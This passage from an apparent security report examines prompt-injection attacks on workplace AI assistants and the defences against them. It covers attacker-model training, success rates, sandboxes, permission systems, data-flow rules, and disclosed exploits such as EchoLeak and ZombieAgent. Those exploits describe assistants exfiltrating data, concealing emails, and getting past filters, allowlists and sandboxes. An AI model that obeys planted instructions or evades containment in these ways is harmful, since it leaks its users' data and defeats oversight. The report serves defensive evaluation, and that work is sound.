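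In *GPT-Red*, a large-scale OpenAI study, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained one model to attack and, at the same time, several others to defend. In each round the attacker may change one thing an outsider could plausibly control, such as an email or a search result. It can try drafts on the defending model and revise them before submitting a final one. The attacker earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task. As the defenders learn to resist one kind of attack, the attacker has to find another. The researchers used several defenders because an attacker trained against only one tended to settle on a narrow set of tricks.

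The attacker, GPT-Red, moved from crude commands to much subtler methods. In one, the planted text imitates the model's own reasoning, so the model treats the attacker's plan as something it has already decided. GPT-Red also compromised a working AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It posed as an administrator to cut an item's price to $0.50, and it achieved two other assigned goals. It had practised on a simulation first, which few outside attackers could do.

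OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Resistance to direct injections that imitate the model's reasoning rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. When the researchers replayed the human attacks from the 2025 competition, none succeeded. GPT-Red's new attacks in the competition's scenarios succeeded less than 4% of the time. In the hardest tests, which used strong attacks and whole types of work left out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted more than half the attacks, and at best 89%.

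This is much better evidence than a score on a fixed list, but OpenAI used GPT-Red for both the training and some of the main tests. A model may learn to resist one attacker's methods without becoming equally resistant to other attackers'. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) quotes results from a Gray Swan benchmark of indirect injections that give some reason for concern. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 20.0% of cases against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5.5. The 20.0% rate doesn't contradict OpenAI's result, since it could correspond to only about 1.5% per attempt. The lack of improvement is harder to explain, because OpenAI's own tests show a clear gain with each model.

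This kind of training also takes a lot of computing. GPT-Red alone used roughly as much as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent commercial models. A company that runs an open-weight model will therefore have this protection only if the model's developer did the training.

### What repetition does to a score

The 4.7% attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.5 was for one attempt. The Decoder reports 33.6% for ten attempts and 63% for a hundred. These figures are from 2025, and newer models have since replaced Opus 4.5, but the figures show how repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success.

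The earlier example of twenty attempts assumed that each had the same independent chance p of succeeding. On that assumption, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 4.7%, this gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured figures are lower, especially for a hundred attempts, probably because 4.7% is an average over cases of very different difficulty. An attacker soon breaks the easy ones, and further attempts at the hard ones achieve little.

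A simple invented example fits the figures closely. Suppose each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of cases and no chance in the other 37%. One attempt succeeds in 0.63 × 7.5% = 4.7% of cases. At least one of ten attempts succeeds in 0.63 × (1 − 0.925^10) = 34% of cases, and at least one of a hundred in 63%. Other mixtures would fit too, and a better attacker might break some of the remaining 37%.

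Anthropic's later published figures for its models show the same pattern. The February 2026 figures are from VentureBeat, and those for the two newest models are from Schneier.

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks (2025) | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10, 63% in 100 | 38%, 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen without safeguards (February 2026) | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | Almost 100% |
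| Claude Opus 4.8, indirect injection benchmark (2026) | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5, indirect injection benchmark (July 2026) | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3% |

The relevant column depends on the attacker. Someone who sends one message to ten thousand companies cares about the first, because even 0.2% would mean about twenty successes. Someone determined to get into one company cares about repeated attempts. A failed attempt has no consequences in the tests, but in practice a supplier who sends a company a hundred slightly different offers is likely to attract attention.

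The type of work can matter as much as the model. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted programming environment, but when it operated a screen its failure rate was 78.6%, and still 57.1% with added safeguards. Newer versions can also be less resistant. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than its predecessor on programming. A company should therefore test again when it changes either the version or the job.

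Developers' scores are also hard to compare. VentureBeat contrasts a robustness score of 0.963, from known attacks on one kind of task, with a 31.5% attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent. The second figure came from an attacker that adapted to the model across 129 test environments, with safeguards off. Google's launch materials for Gemini 3 claimed stronger resistance but gave no number. A developer can therefore look less secure because it tests harder and publishes more.

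By July 2026 the browser figure had fallen to zero. No attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Part of the improvement may come from safeguards in Anthropic's own software, which a company building its own assistant around the model might not have. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real ones, zero failures in 129 would be consistent with a true failure rate of about 2%.

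### Attacks that alter the task without replacing it

In most of these tests, the attacker wants something unrelated to the user's request or plainly against it. But the supplier in the purchasing example may only want to look better in the comparison that the buyer asked the assistant to produce.

Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) built 90 test cases of this kind in *Beyond Instruction Override*. In one, a user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to base the refund on the platform's order record. The record allows $899.99, but the buyer has submitted evidence with a figure of $1,074.99. If the agent pays the higher amount, it has used the right tool for the right task but entered the wrong number.

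The researchers define an attack by the source's authority, not by the text's wording. Planted text is an injection if it is meant to settle a question that its source has no right to settle. A supplier may state its own price, and a lie about its delivery record is ordinary misinformation. But a supplier has no right to set the buyer's purchasing policy or waive the penalty clause on the buyer's behalf, so an offer that describes that policy or says the buyer has already waived the clause is an injection, even if it contains no command.

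For each case, the researchers wrote several versions of the attack, all aimed at the same harmful result. One simply demanded the larger refund. Others cited a false rule, warned of false consequences, claimed the system could not process a smaller amount, reinterpreted the figure in the record, or misstated the authorised total. Across five models with no added defence, the attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time on average. False rules worked best of these, at 21.2%, compared with 15.0% for plain demands.

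A filter that removed suspected injections cut the success rate of the plain demands to 2.4%. It was much less effective against statements that looked like information. The success rate fell only from 12.4% to 9.5% for attacks that reinterpreted a figure, and from 18.6% to 12.1% for those that misstated a fact. Repeating the user's request after the outside text reduced the overall average success rate to 10.4%. Restricting which tools the agent could use barely helped, since the agent needed the refund tool anyway.

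These results matter for summaries and document review, where the attacker wants to change the answer itself. In 38 of the 90 cases, the harm was in free text, such as an email or a note explaining a decision. A filter trained to recognise commands has little to detect in such text, and the same may be true of a person who reads only the summary.

In every test, the user also specified which source should settle the question. Agents that explicitly resisted nearly always cited that source, which suggests that naming it helps, although the study did not test requests that left it out. Office workers rarely name one. A buyer who asks for "the best offer" has not said whether to trust the supplier's account of past prices or the company's own archive, so real assistants may do worse. On the other hand, the researchers chose tasks in which the planted claim was certain to matter, while many false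 claims in real documents would have no effect.

### From a test score to an organisation's risk

These tests can measure the share of attacks a model follows, but not how often attacks arrive in ordinary work, because researchers plant the attacks themselves. A model that follows 0.2% of the attacks it reads would follow about one every four years if it read ten a month, and about one every seven weeks if it read ten a day. Estimating how often attacks arrive requires observing real email, web pages and documents.

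The tests also cannot measure how much harm a successful attack would do. A simulated mailbox contains invented secrets, and the test code records only that one of them leaked. In a real company, the same mistake might expose something trivial or ten years of contracts, and someone might notice in time to stop it. Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading their absolute rates as measures of security in real deployments.

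Scores are still useful for choosing between models, as long as the same attackers tested them in the same way. How well a score applies to a company's own use depends on how the company gets the model. A company that contracts for a service can ask the vendor whether it tested the version and safeguards the company will use. Staff who use an unapproved public service may be using an equally resistant model, but the company has no control over its version or settings. A company that builds its own assistant around a downloaded model has changed the surrounding software, so it needs to rerun the tests with its own tools and documents.

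## Tests of external limits: sandboxes, permissions and data-flow rules

External limits are meant for the attacks that a model follows despite its training. In May 2026, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reported that single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a Gray Swan benchmark. After 100 adaptive attempts, the success rate was around 5–6%.

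Developers use three main kinds of limit. A sandbox restricts the files and network addresses a program can reach. Permissions restrict which tools the model may call and with what inputs. Data-flow rules track where information came from and restrict what it may influence and who may receive it.

### The layers of a sandbox

Suppose the purchasing assistant writes small programs to turn the suppliers' price tables into one spreadsheet. Hidden text in an offer might lead it to write a program that copies the buyer's saved passwords instead. A sandbox adds several layers of protection against such a program.

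The outermost layer separates the assistant's programs from the rest of the computer. With process isolation, the programs run on the ordinary operating system, which blocks any request outside set limits. A virtual machine is a stronger barrier because it imitates a separate computer with its own operating system. Anthropic uses process isolation for Claude Code, which runs on programmers' own machines. Claude Cowork, its product for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine because Anthropic doesn't expect office staff to judge technical commands.

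File rules limit which folders the programs can read or change. The only folders on the computer that are visible from inside Cowork's virtual machine are the one the user has selected and Claude's own settings folder. The user can make a folder read-only, or allow changes but no deletions. A shortcut inside a permitted folder may point to a file outside it, so the software has to follow the shortcut before it checks the file's location.

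The network layer sends every connection through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks the destination against an allowlist of approved addresses. For the spreadsheet job, the allowlist could be empty.

Passwords and access keys can stay outside the sandbox, so that an injection cannot leak them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes how the cloud version of Claude Code does this. Programs in the sandbox hold only a substitute credential with narrow powers. When a program tries to save code to GitHub, a proxy checks the substitute, the destination and the change, and only then attaches the real credential.

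Finally, a tool can discard its files after each session. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a container on Anthropic's servers, and the container's files disappear when the session ends. An injection therefore can't leave a file there to misdirect a later session. Assistants with a memory or a permanent workspace lack this protection, and Anthropic warns that injected text saved in either will load again each time the agent starts.

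### Why file limits and network limits need each other

A program that can read a secret can send it anywhere if the sandbox doesn't limit network access. Even a program that cannot reach the internet may be able to change a file that another program later runs outside the sandbox, unless the sandbox also limits file access. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code gives start-up scripts and the tool's own settings as examples of such files. The buyer might open a new window the next morning and unknowingly run the attacker's program with her full access.

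In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an employee by email to launch Claude Code with a prepared prompt. The prompt read like routine instructions, but one step sent cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude completed that step in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the user, so the model had no obvious reason to distrust it. Anthropic concludes that only the environment can stop an attack like this, by keeping the credentials out of reach or blocking the upload. A single prompt can't give a general failure rate, but the exercise shows that a low score for *indirect* injection doesn't measure the risk from malicious instructions that a user is tricked into entering.

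### Two commercial designs and their current settings

Anthropic launched the Claude Code sandbox in October 2025, partly to reduce interruptions. Inside the sandbox, the agent may run commands without asking. Anthropic says this cut permission requests by 84% in its internal use. The company also published the sandbox's code so outsiders can inspect it.

According to Anthropic's documentation as of October 2026, Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and applies only to commands that Claude runs through the command line. Claude's built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, and connectors that run on the user's machine have the user's full access. On Windows, the sandbox works only inside a Linux subsystem. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code by default runs the commands without it. Claude may also retry a command outside the sandbox after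 it fails inside, and some settings allow this without asking the user.

Administrators can close most of these gaps. They can make Claude Code refuse to start without the sandbox, turn off the retries, or run the entire program inside a container or virtual machine. A company that has confirmed only that its coding tool has a sandbox doesn't yet know whether these gaps are closed.

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode removes features from a hosted service instead of isolating programs on the user's computer. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it in February for enterprise, education and healthcare plans, and OpenAI extended it to personal and self-serve business accounts in June. In this mode, ChatGPT browses only saved copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. The mode also turns off file downloads, long research tasks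 and the agent that operates websites. It restricts images in replies, which blocks one of the exfiltration routes Willison described.

OpenAI's current help page, *Lockdown Mode*, lists important exceptions. In company-managed workspaces, the mode doesn't automatically turn off connected apps, so administrators have to choose which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI advises them not to enable actions whose effects an attacker could see. The mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and people with personal accounts can turn the mode off for a single chat. OpenAI also says it cannot guarantee that no data will leak. Neither the announcement nor the help page gives results from an attack test, so they describe what the mode is meant to block but not how often it fails.

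### Leaks through approved destinations

An allowlist checks the address data is sent to, which may not determine who receives it. Claude Cowork needs to contact Anthropic's service, so that address was on its allowlist. Someone outside the company then reported that a malicious file in the user's workspace could lead Claude to upload other files to the attacker's account on the same service. The proxy allowed the upload because the address was approved. Anthropic acknowledges that the data got out even though the sandbox worked perfectly. It now thinks of each approved address as permission to do anything that a program can do there. It fixed the problem by adding another proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own credential.

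The purchasing assistant's mail server poses the same problem. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that once a sandbox permits email, an injection can make the assistant send sensitive data in a plausible message. The network layer can't distinguish an email that sends contract prices to a rival from a legitimate one.

Sandboxes can also fail because of the software around them. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let Claude Code run an attacker's code before the user had agreed to trust the project folder. The company found that established isolation tools held up well but that its own newer proxy failed. In 2026, Anthropic and other developers disclosed that agents had reached outside systems from misconfigured test environments.

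Isolation also limits what the buyer's own security team can see, because monitoring software on the computer can't observe what happens inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators collect activity logs afterwards, but admits that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### Permissions for each tool call

A permission system can be much more selective than a network allowlist because it can check the message being sent and its recipient, rather than only the connection to the mail server. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) places a program between the model and its tools that checks every call against a list of rules. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on the details of the call. The program blocks any call that no rule allows.

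When the assistant compares the offers, the rules might let it open three files, search the archive for one part number, and send email only to the buyer. Writing these rules by hand for every request would take too long, so a language model drafts them from the user's request and proposes changes as the work proceeds.

Those changes are the difficult part. An old contract might show that the part used to have a different number, so the assistant legitimately needs to search more widely. A hidden line in an offer might also lead the drafting model to propose a rule that allows email to outsiders. Progent uses a logic solver, an ordinary program, to check whether the new rules would allow anything the old ones did not. If they would, the change needs approval. A change that only narrows the rules takes effect automatically. The solver cannot distinguish the legitimate search from the illegitimate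 email, so whoever approves the change has to make that judgment.

On the *AgentDojo* simulated workplace, Progent cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, and most of the remaining failures involved harmful tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. In these tests the software approved every proposed loosening of the rules, to imitate a user who never refuses. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every proposed loosening, no attack on *AgentDojo* succeeded. Only 6% of the proposed rule changes needed approval, so such review might be practical.

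### An independent test of Progent

*AgentDojo* uses a fixed list of attacks, and such lists had badly overstated the strength of training and filters. Shi and colleagues also tried some adaptive attacks on the model that drafts the rules, and report success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%. In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues ran a similar test on a much weaker model, a self-hosted Qwen2.5-7B. Their adaptive attack presented the harmful action as a routine, already authorised step, to try to get the drafting model to add it to the rules.

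| Application | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Team chat | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Email, calendar and files | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Average tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The averages include the email and calendar tasks, where no attack worked even without a defence. For banking and team chat alone, the averages are about 39%, 6% and 4%.

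Oddly, the adaptive attack did worse than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the disguise also made the instruction less forceful, so the agent itself was less likely to follow it. The 2.6% may therefore reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. They used one attack template, eight user tasks per application, and one small model that both acted as the agent and drafted the rules. They did not try an attack that stayed within the tools already allowed. They also work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same principle. It is encouraging that Progent did not fail at the first adaptive attempt, but they put far less effort into attacking it than Nasr and colleagues put into breaking twelve model-level defences.

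A better test might assume that the model is already compromised, because an external limit should hold even when the model offers no resistance. *Bounded Agents* (2026) simulates this by injecting the attacker's actions directly. In a separate comparison with a live model, no attack succeeded against either the paper's own permission system or Progent with hand-written rules. During those attacks, the agent with Progent still completed 59.7% of the banking tasks and 88.5% of the office tasks.

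### What strict permissions cost

In the test by Narisetty and colleagues, Progent reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. Shi and colleagues reported only a small loss. One likely reason for the difference is that a weak model drafted the rules in the test by Narisetty and colleagues.

The kind of task also affects how much work an agent can complete under these rules. Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested Progent in *ROPE* using AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks in which the agent may learn what it has to do only along the way. GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of the tasks with no defence and 6.7% with Progent. Ma and colleagues attribute the drop to rules based only on the initial request, which block steps that nobody could have foreseen. Their explanation makes sense, although they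 were promoting a rival design and so had an interest in the comparison.

In a small test, *aiAuthZ* (2026) put a strict list of approved payees in front of a banking agent. Task completion without attacks fell from 100% to 80% because the list blocked one legitimate first payment to a new payee. A purchasing department could have the same problem with every new supplier. The list also blocked seven calls aimed at the attacker's goals, but it did not improve the attack success rate because the two models had resisted every attack without it.

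Ma and colleagues try to avoid this loss with a design called ROPE, which checks where a sensitive detail came from. For a payment, it might require the account number to appear in the user's request, in a message from an authenticated sender whom the user named, or in the company's own protected records. The assistant could then pay a new supplier whose details are in the supplier register, but not an account that appears only in an offer. With ROPE, GPT-4o-mini completed 36.7% of the AgentDyn tasks, and attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time, compared with 49.6% without a defence.

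Strict limits suit fixed procedures much better. *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (Weng, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which staff digitally sign a sequence of steps in advance. The software releases one step at a time and checks that each tool call fits it, so a misdirected model can't skip a budget check or change a field beyond what the signed step allows. The paper reports near-zero attack success with acceptable performance on ordinary work, but the method is not meant for assistants that choose freely among tools as they go.

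### Labels that travel with the data

ROPE's check on an account number is a simple use of information-flow control, in which software labels each piece of data and keeps the labels attached as the data moves. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a fuller version built at Microsoft. FIDES gives every item an integrity label, either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a confidentiality label that lists who may read it.

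When the software combines items, the result gets the more cautious label. Anything that includes untrusted text is untrusted, and only people who may read every part may read the whole. If an old contract is open to the buyer and the legal team, and an offer is open to the buyer and its supplier, then text that draws on both is open only to the buyer:

{buyer, legal team} ∩ {buyer, supplier} = {buyer}

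FIDES can then apply two rules before a tool call:

- *Trusted action:* a call with consequences may go ahead only if the choice of tool and all the details of the call have the label T.
- *Permitted flow:* data may go to a destination only if everyone who can read that destination may read the data.

An email that sends the old contract prices to a supplier breaks the permitted-flow rule, whatever led the model to write it. If the model reads hidden text in an offer and then decides to accept the offer, that decision is labeled U and breaks the trusted-action rule.

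In an ordinary agent, the trusted-action rule would be as restrictive as the Biba model, because everything the agent wrote after reading one offer would count as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text in a variable (a named container) and showing the main model only the name. The model can then call a tool to send the contents of "offer 1" to the buyer without reading them. The rules can require a trusted recipient while allowing an untrusted message body.

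When a model has to read the text before the work can continue, FIDES uses a separate model that has no tools. FIDES can also restrict that model's answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no, that leaves no room for an instruction.

### CaMeL and planning before reading

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* traces this division of work to the "dual LLM" pattern that Willison proposed in 2023. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), both FIDES and an earlier system called CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) put the pattern into practice. Debenedetti, who had also led the work on *AgentDojo*, introduced CaMeL with other researchers in 2025. Based on the description in *CaMeLoT* (2026), it would handle the buyer's request roughly like this:

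1. A planning model reads the request but none of the offers. It writes a short program that opens the three offers, extracts the price and delivery date from each, looks up earlier prices, and shows the buyer a comparison.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. Whenever the program needs a fact from an offer, the interpreter gives the offer to a reading model that has no tools. It stores the answer with tags that record its source and who may read it.
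4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small piece of code that examines the tool, the details and their tags, and then allows or denies the call.

A hidden request for the contract archive can't take effect because the planning model never receives it and the reading model can't search or send anything. Hidden text can still change a value, for example by making the reading model report the price of a $9 part as $7.

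Narisetty and colleagues cite published results in which CaMeL completed 77% of *AgentDojo* tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No attack within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens, so a company would pay nearly three times as much for the model and get slightly fewer tasks done. That may well be worthwhile for an assistant that can send out contract prices.

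With suitable rules, FIDES also stopped every attack in *AgentDojo*. Costa and colleagues report that, with rules enforced, it completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with o1, an early reasoning model. When they turned the rules off, practical attacks also succeeded against FIDES, so the security comes from the rules. Hiding text from the main model helps the agent complete tasks when those rules are strict.

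### Where data-flow rules stop working

In some tasks, the next step depends on outside text. For example, the buyer might ask the assistant to read a supplier's email and carry out any reasonable requests in it. A plan written beforehand cannot include those steps. Narisetty and colleagues call such tasks the deepest open problem in this field, and note that CaMeL handles them by asking the user to endorse the action.

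These systems also depend on data being labeled correctly at the start. They treat whatever the user types as trusted, so the prompt in Anthropic's February exercise would have become part of the plan. A permitted-flow rule might still have stopped the credentials from leaving. Narisetty and colleagues add that FIDES treats an item left unlabeled as trusted.

A subtler leak comes from which actions the agent takes. Suppose it asks a supplier for a new quote only if the old contract price was above $10. The message may contain nothing secret, but the supplier learns something about the old price from receiving it. Costa and colleagues restrict direct flows of data and accept this kind of leak, because preventing it would mean forbidding almost any visible action once the agent has read something confidential. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two leaks of this general type in their own system.

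### What people approve

Most of these designs leave the hardest cases to a person. Users of Claude Code approved about 93% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's usage data. Most of the requests were presumably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless. But most of the paid developers in the company's earlier test let a dangerous command through, and together the two results suggest that many people approve by habit. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, though they also interrupted the agent more often while it worked.

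Limits can at least reduce the number of permission requests. If a programmer would otherwise see 50 requests a day, an 84% reduction leaves eight. People may read eight requests more carefully than 50, but the reduction isn't evidence that they do. Human review got a perfect score in the Progent study, but the purpose of that experiment was to review permissions, which is easier than noticing one bad request during a busy afternoon.

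The wording of an approval request matters too, because a buyer can answer "Send the 2019 pump contract to this address outside the company?" but is unlikely to know whether to approve a line of code.

### The purchasing assistant under four set-ups

The same doctored offer can do very different amounts of damage depending on the limits around the assistant. Four set-ups are worth comparing:

- *No limits:* the assistant can read the buyer's files and the whole contract archive, email anyone, and use the open internet.
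- *Sandbox only:* it works in a disposable environment that contains the offers, and can connect only to the archive and the mail server. It can still email anyone.
- *Sandbox with narrow permissions:* it can also search the archive only for the part in question, and send email only to the buyer.
- *Data-flow rules:* it works in the same sandbox and keeps its wider search and email, but an interpreter like CaMeL's controls both.

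The table is based on reasoning, not an experiment. Its assumptions are that the buyer asked only for a comparison, that the model follows the hidden text whenever it reads it, and that the limits work as intended.

| Can the hidden text cause this harm? | No limits | Sandbox only | Sandbox with narrow permissions | Data-flow rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved passwords go to an unknown website | Yes | No | No | No |
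| Old contract prices go to a rival by email | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The assistant accepts an offer in the buyer's name | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| An outsider learns a secret from the pattern of actions | Yes | Yes | Unlikely | Possible if the plan contacts outsiders |
| The buyer receives a rigged comparison | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, though separate reading can limit it |

The sandbox alone prevents password theft but not two of the most serious harms for a purchasing department, because the company has approved the archive and the mail server as tools. Narrow permissions stop both harms with fairly simple rules, but the buyer has to send her own replies, and someone has to widen the search when a part number changes. Data-flow rules are worth the added burden mainly when one job needs all three parts of the lethal trifecta.

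A rigged comparison still passes every check, even when answers must follow a fixed form. A choice among three suppliers carries at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits of information, far too little to hold an instruction, but a dishonest supplier only needs to control that choice. Having the model read each offer separately would help somewhat, because hidden text in one offer could then misstate that supplier's own price or penalty clause but couldn't alter its rivals' figures. This protection would disappear if a model later read all three offers together to write the recommendation.

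A company can impose these limits only where it controls the software around the model. With an unapproved public service, a buyer could turn on Lockdown Mode in her personal account, but the company couldn't require it or check that she had. Under a contract, the company can use whatever settings the vendor provides and decide which of its own systems to connect. If it builds its own assistant, it can adopt any of these designs, wherever the model runs, but its staff must write and maintain the rules.

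## Case reports: flaws disclosed in approved workplace assistants and agents

A company that buys an AI service relies mostly on limits the vendor designed. Security researchers test those limits by attacking the finished product, report any flaws to the vendor, and usually publish the details after a fix. Organisations had already approved most of the products in these reports and connected them to real mail, files and code.

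### EchoLeak: a leak from one email

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider steal company data by sending one email. Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found it in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim's account.

The attacker could not use Copilot, which was open only to the organisation's staff. But Copilot could read any file the victim could open, as well as her mailbox, which anyone could add to by emailing her. Even if she never opened the attacker's email, an ordinary request, such as asking for a summary of her recent messages, could lead Copilot to retrieve it. The attacker's text and the company's private documents were then in the same input.

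The leak took four steps:

1. *The email passed a filter.* Microsoft used a classifier, a model trained to recognise injections, to screen what Copilot read. The planted text looked like a normal business request to the human recipient, so the classifier let it through. The text also told Copilot not to mention the email in its answer.
2. *Copilot put private data into a link.* The planted text led it to pick out sensitive details and write them into a web address belonging to the attacker. Microsoft's software was supposed to remove outside links from answers, but it missed one of the standard ways of writing them.
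3. *The link became an image.* Copilot wrote the address as the location of an image, so the browser would load it without a click.
4. *A Microsoft service forwarded the request.* The browser could load images only from a list of approved addresses, which excluded the attacker's server. But the list included a service belonging to Teams, Microsoft's chat program, that fetches content from other addresses on request. The browser contacted Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker.

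The victim saw at most what looked like a broken image. Researchers call this kind of attack zero-click because she didn't have to follow a link or approve anything, although she did have to use Copilot.

Of the three protections that failed, only the classifier relied on a model's judgement. The link filter and the list of approved addresses were external limits, and they failed because their rules had gaps that a better model would not have closed. Copilot's permission check worked, but the attacker could still reach everything the victim was allowed to open.

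Microsoft started fixing the flaw in the spring and deployed a full fix on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. It published an advisory on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711 (CVE numbers are the standard public labels for security flaws). Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

Reddy and Gujral nevertheless call EchoLeak the first known case of someone weaponising prompt injection to steal data from a production system, which seems too strong. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier demonstrations by researchers of data theft from Bing Chat in 2023 and from Microsoft 365 Copilot itself in August 2024. Aim made the narrower claim that it had found the first zero-click vulnerability in an AI product, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

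Reddy and Gujral suggest several defences. One is much like spotlighting, which adaptive attackers beat more than 95% of the time. A better one is to keep email from outside the company away from internal files, though Copilot then can't answer questions that need both. Microsoft reportedly added options to exclude outside email in some contexts.

### Later Copilot flaws with similar routes out

Microsoft's fix closed the route that EchoLeak used, but in June 2026 Varonis, a data security company, disclosed another, SearchLeak, in the enterprise version of Copilot's search. Clubic's *Comment Microsoft 365 Copilot a pu transformer Bing en relais d'exfiltration* describes how it worked. The victim clicked a link that led to the genuine Microsoft site and contained a prepared request. Copilot treated the request as an instruction, searched the victim's mail and files, and put what it found into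 an image address. Microsoft's software disabled the image only after the browser had begun to load it. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, then forwarded the browser's request for the image, as Teams had in EchoLeak.

Microsoft fixed SearchLeak in early June, and Varonis reported no criminal use. According to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026), Varonis called the flaw critical, while Microsoft scored its severity at 6.5 out of 10, partly because the victim had to click.

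The team that found EchoLeak, by then at Cato AI Labs, later found three more zero-click routes in Microsoft 365 Copilot and named them ReLeak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that all three began with an email that got past Microsoft's injection classifier. One route again used an image and Bing. In another, Copilot created a document containing the attacker's address, and Microsoft's background software contacted that address while processing the file.

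The remaining route used the sandbox where Copilot runs code. Microsoft had documented this sandbox as blocking outgoing network traffic, according to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, but the researchers bypassed the block and sent data directly to an outside server. Customers who had read the documentation had good reason to rely on the sandbox and could not easily have discovered the gap. The researchers reported the three flaws in July and August 2026, and Microsoft has since patched them all. Cato knew of no affected customers.

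Approved addresses have caused security problems for other vendors too. Agentforce is the AI agent platform of Salesforce, whose software stores companies' customer records. Brodt and colleagues report that the registration of an approved address in Agentforce had expired, so anyone could buy the address for $5 and use it to receive stolen records.

### ZombieAgent and instructions saved in memory

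In EchoLeak, the planted text affected Copilot only when a search retrieved the email. Instructions in an assistant's memory can last much longer. Many assistants save notes about a user, such as her job or preferred writing style, and the software adds them to the model's input in later conversations. If planted text leads the model to save the attacker's instructions as a note, they remain even after the user deletes the original email.

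In January 2026, the security company Radware disclosed ZombieAgent, an attack on ChatGPT. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026), the attack used ChatGPT's connections to other applications and needed no click from the user. An email or file that ChatGPT read could make it send out private data or save malicious instructions in its memory. Brodt and colleagues add that the attack could copy itself to other victims.

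The data left one character at a time, through web addresses the attacker had prepared. Software that only stops a model from writing private data into an address would miss this, because the addresses are already complete and the data is encoded in which ones the model opens and in what order.

Brodt and colleagues distinguish two ways an attack can persist beyond the conversation in which it started. In retrieval-dependent persistence, the injected text stays in an email, document or calendar entry until a search brings it back. In retrieval-independent persistence, the text is stored in the assistant's memory and affects later conversations whatever the user asks about. If a planted email were relevant to one request in 50, it would reach the model about 20 times in 1,000 requests, while a memory note that the software always includes would reach it all 1,000 times.

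Memory can also give an attacker continuing control. In an October 2024 demonstration, ChatGPT's memory contained an instruction to keep checking a GitHub page for new orders. The attacker could then change those orders without getting another injection past the assistant's defences.

### The August 2026 Copilot disclosure

On 18 August 2026, Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) described another Copilot flaw that involved memory. That week, SC Media's brief *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) mentioned an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, apparently CoSnitch, that had leaked a password. But Varonis names the affected product as Copilot Personal, the consumer version. A company that had approved only Microsoft 365 Copilot was therefore not exposed through that product, although some staff might have connected work accounts to Copilot Personal.

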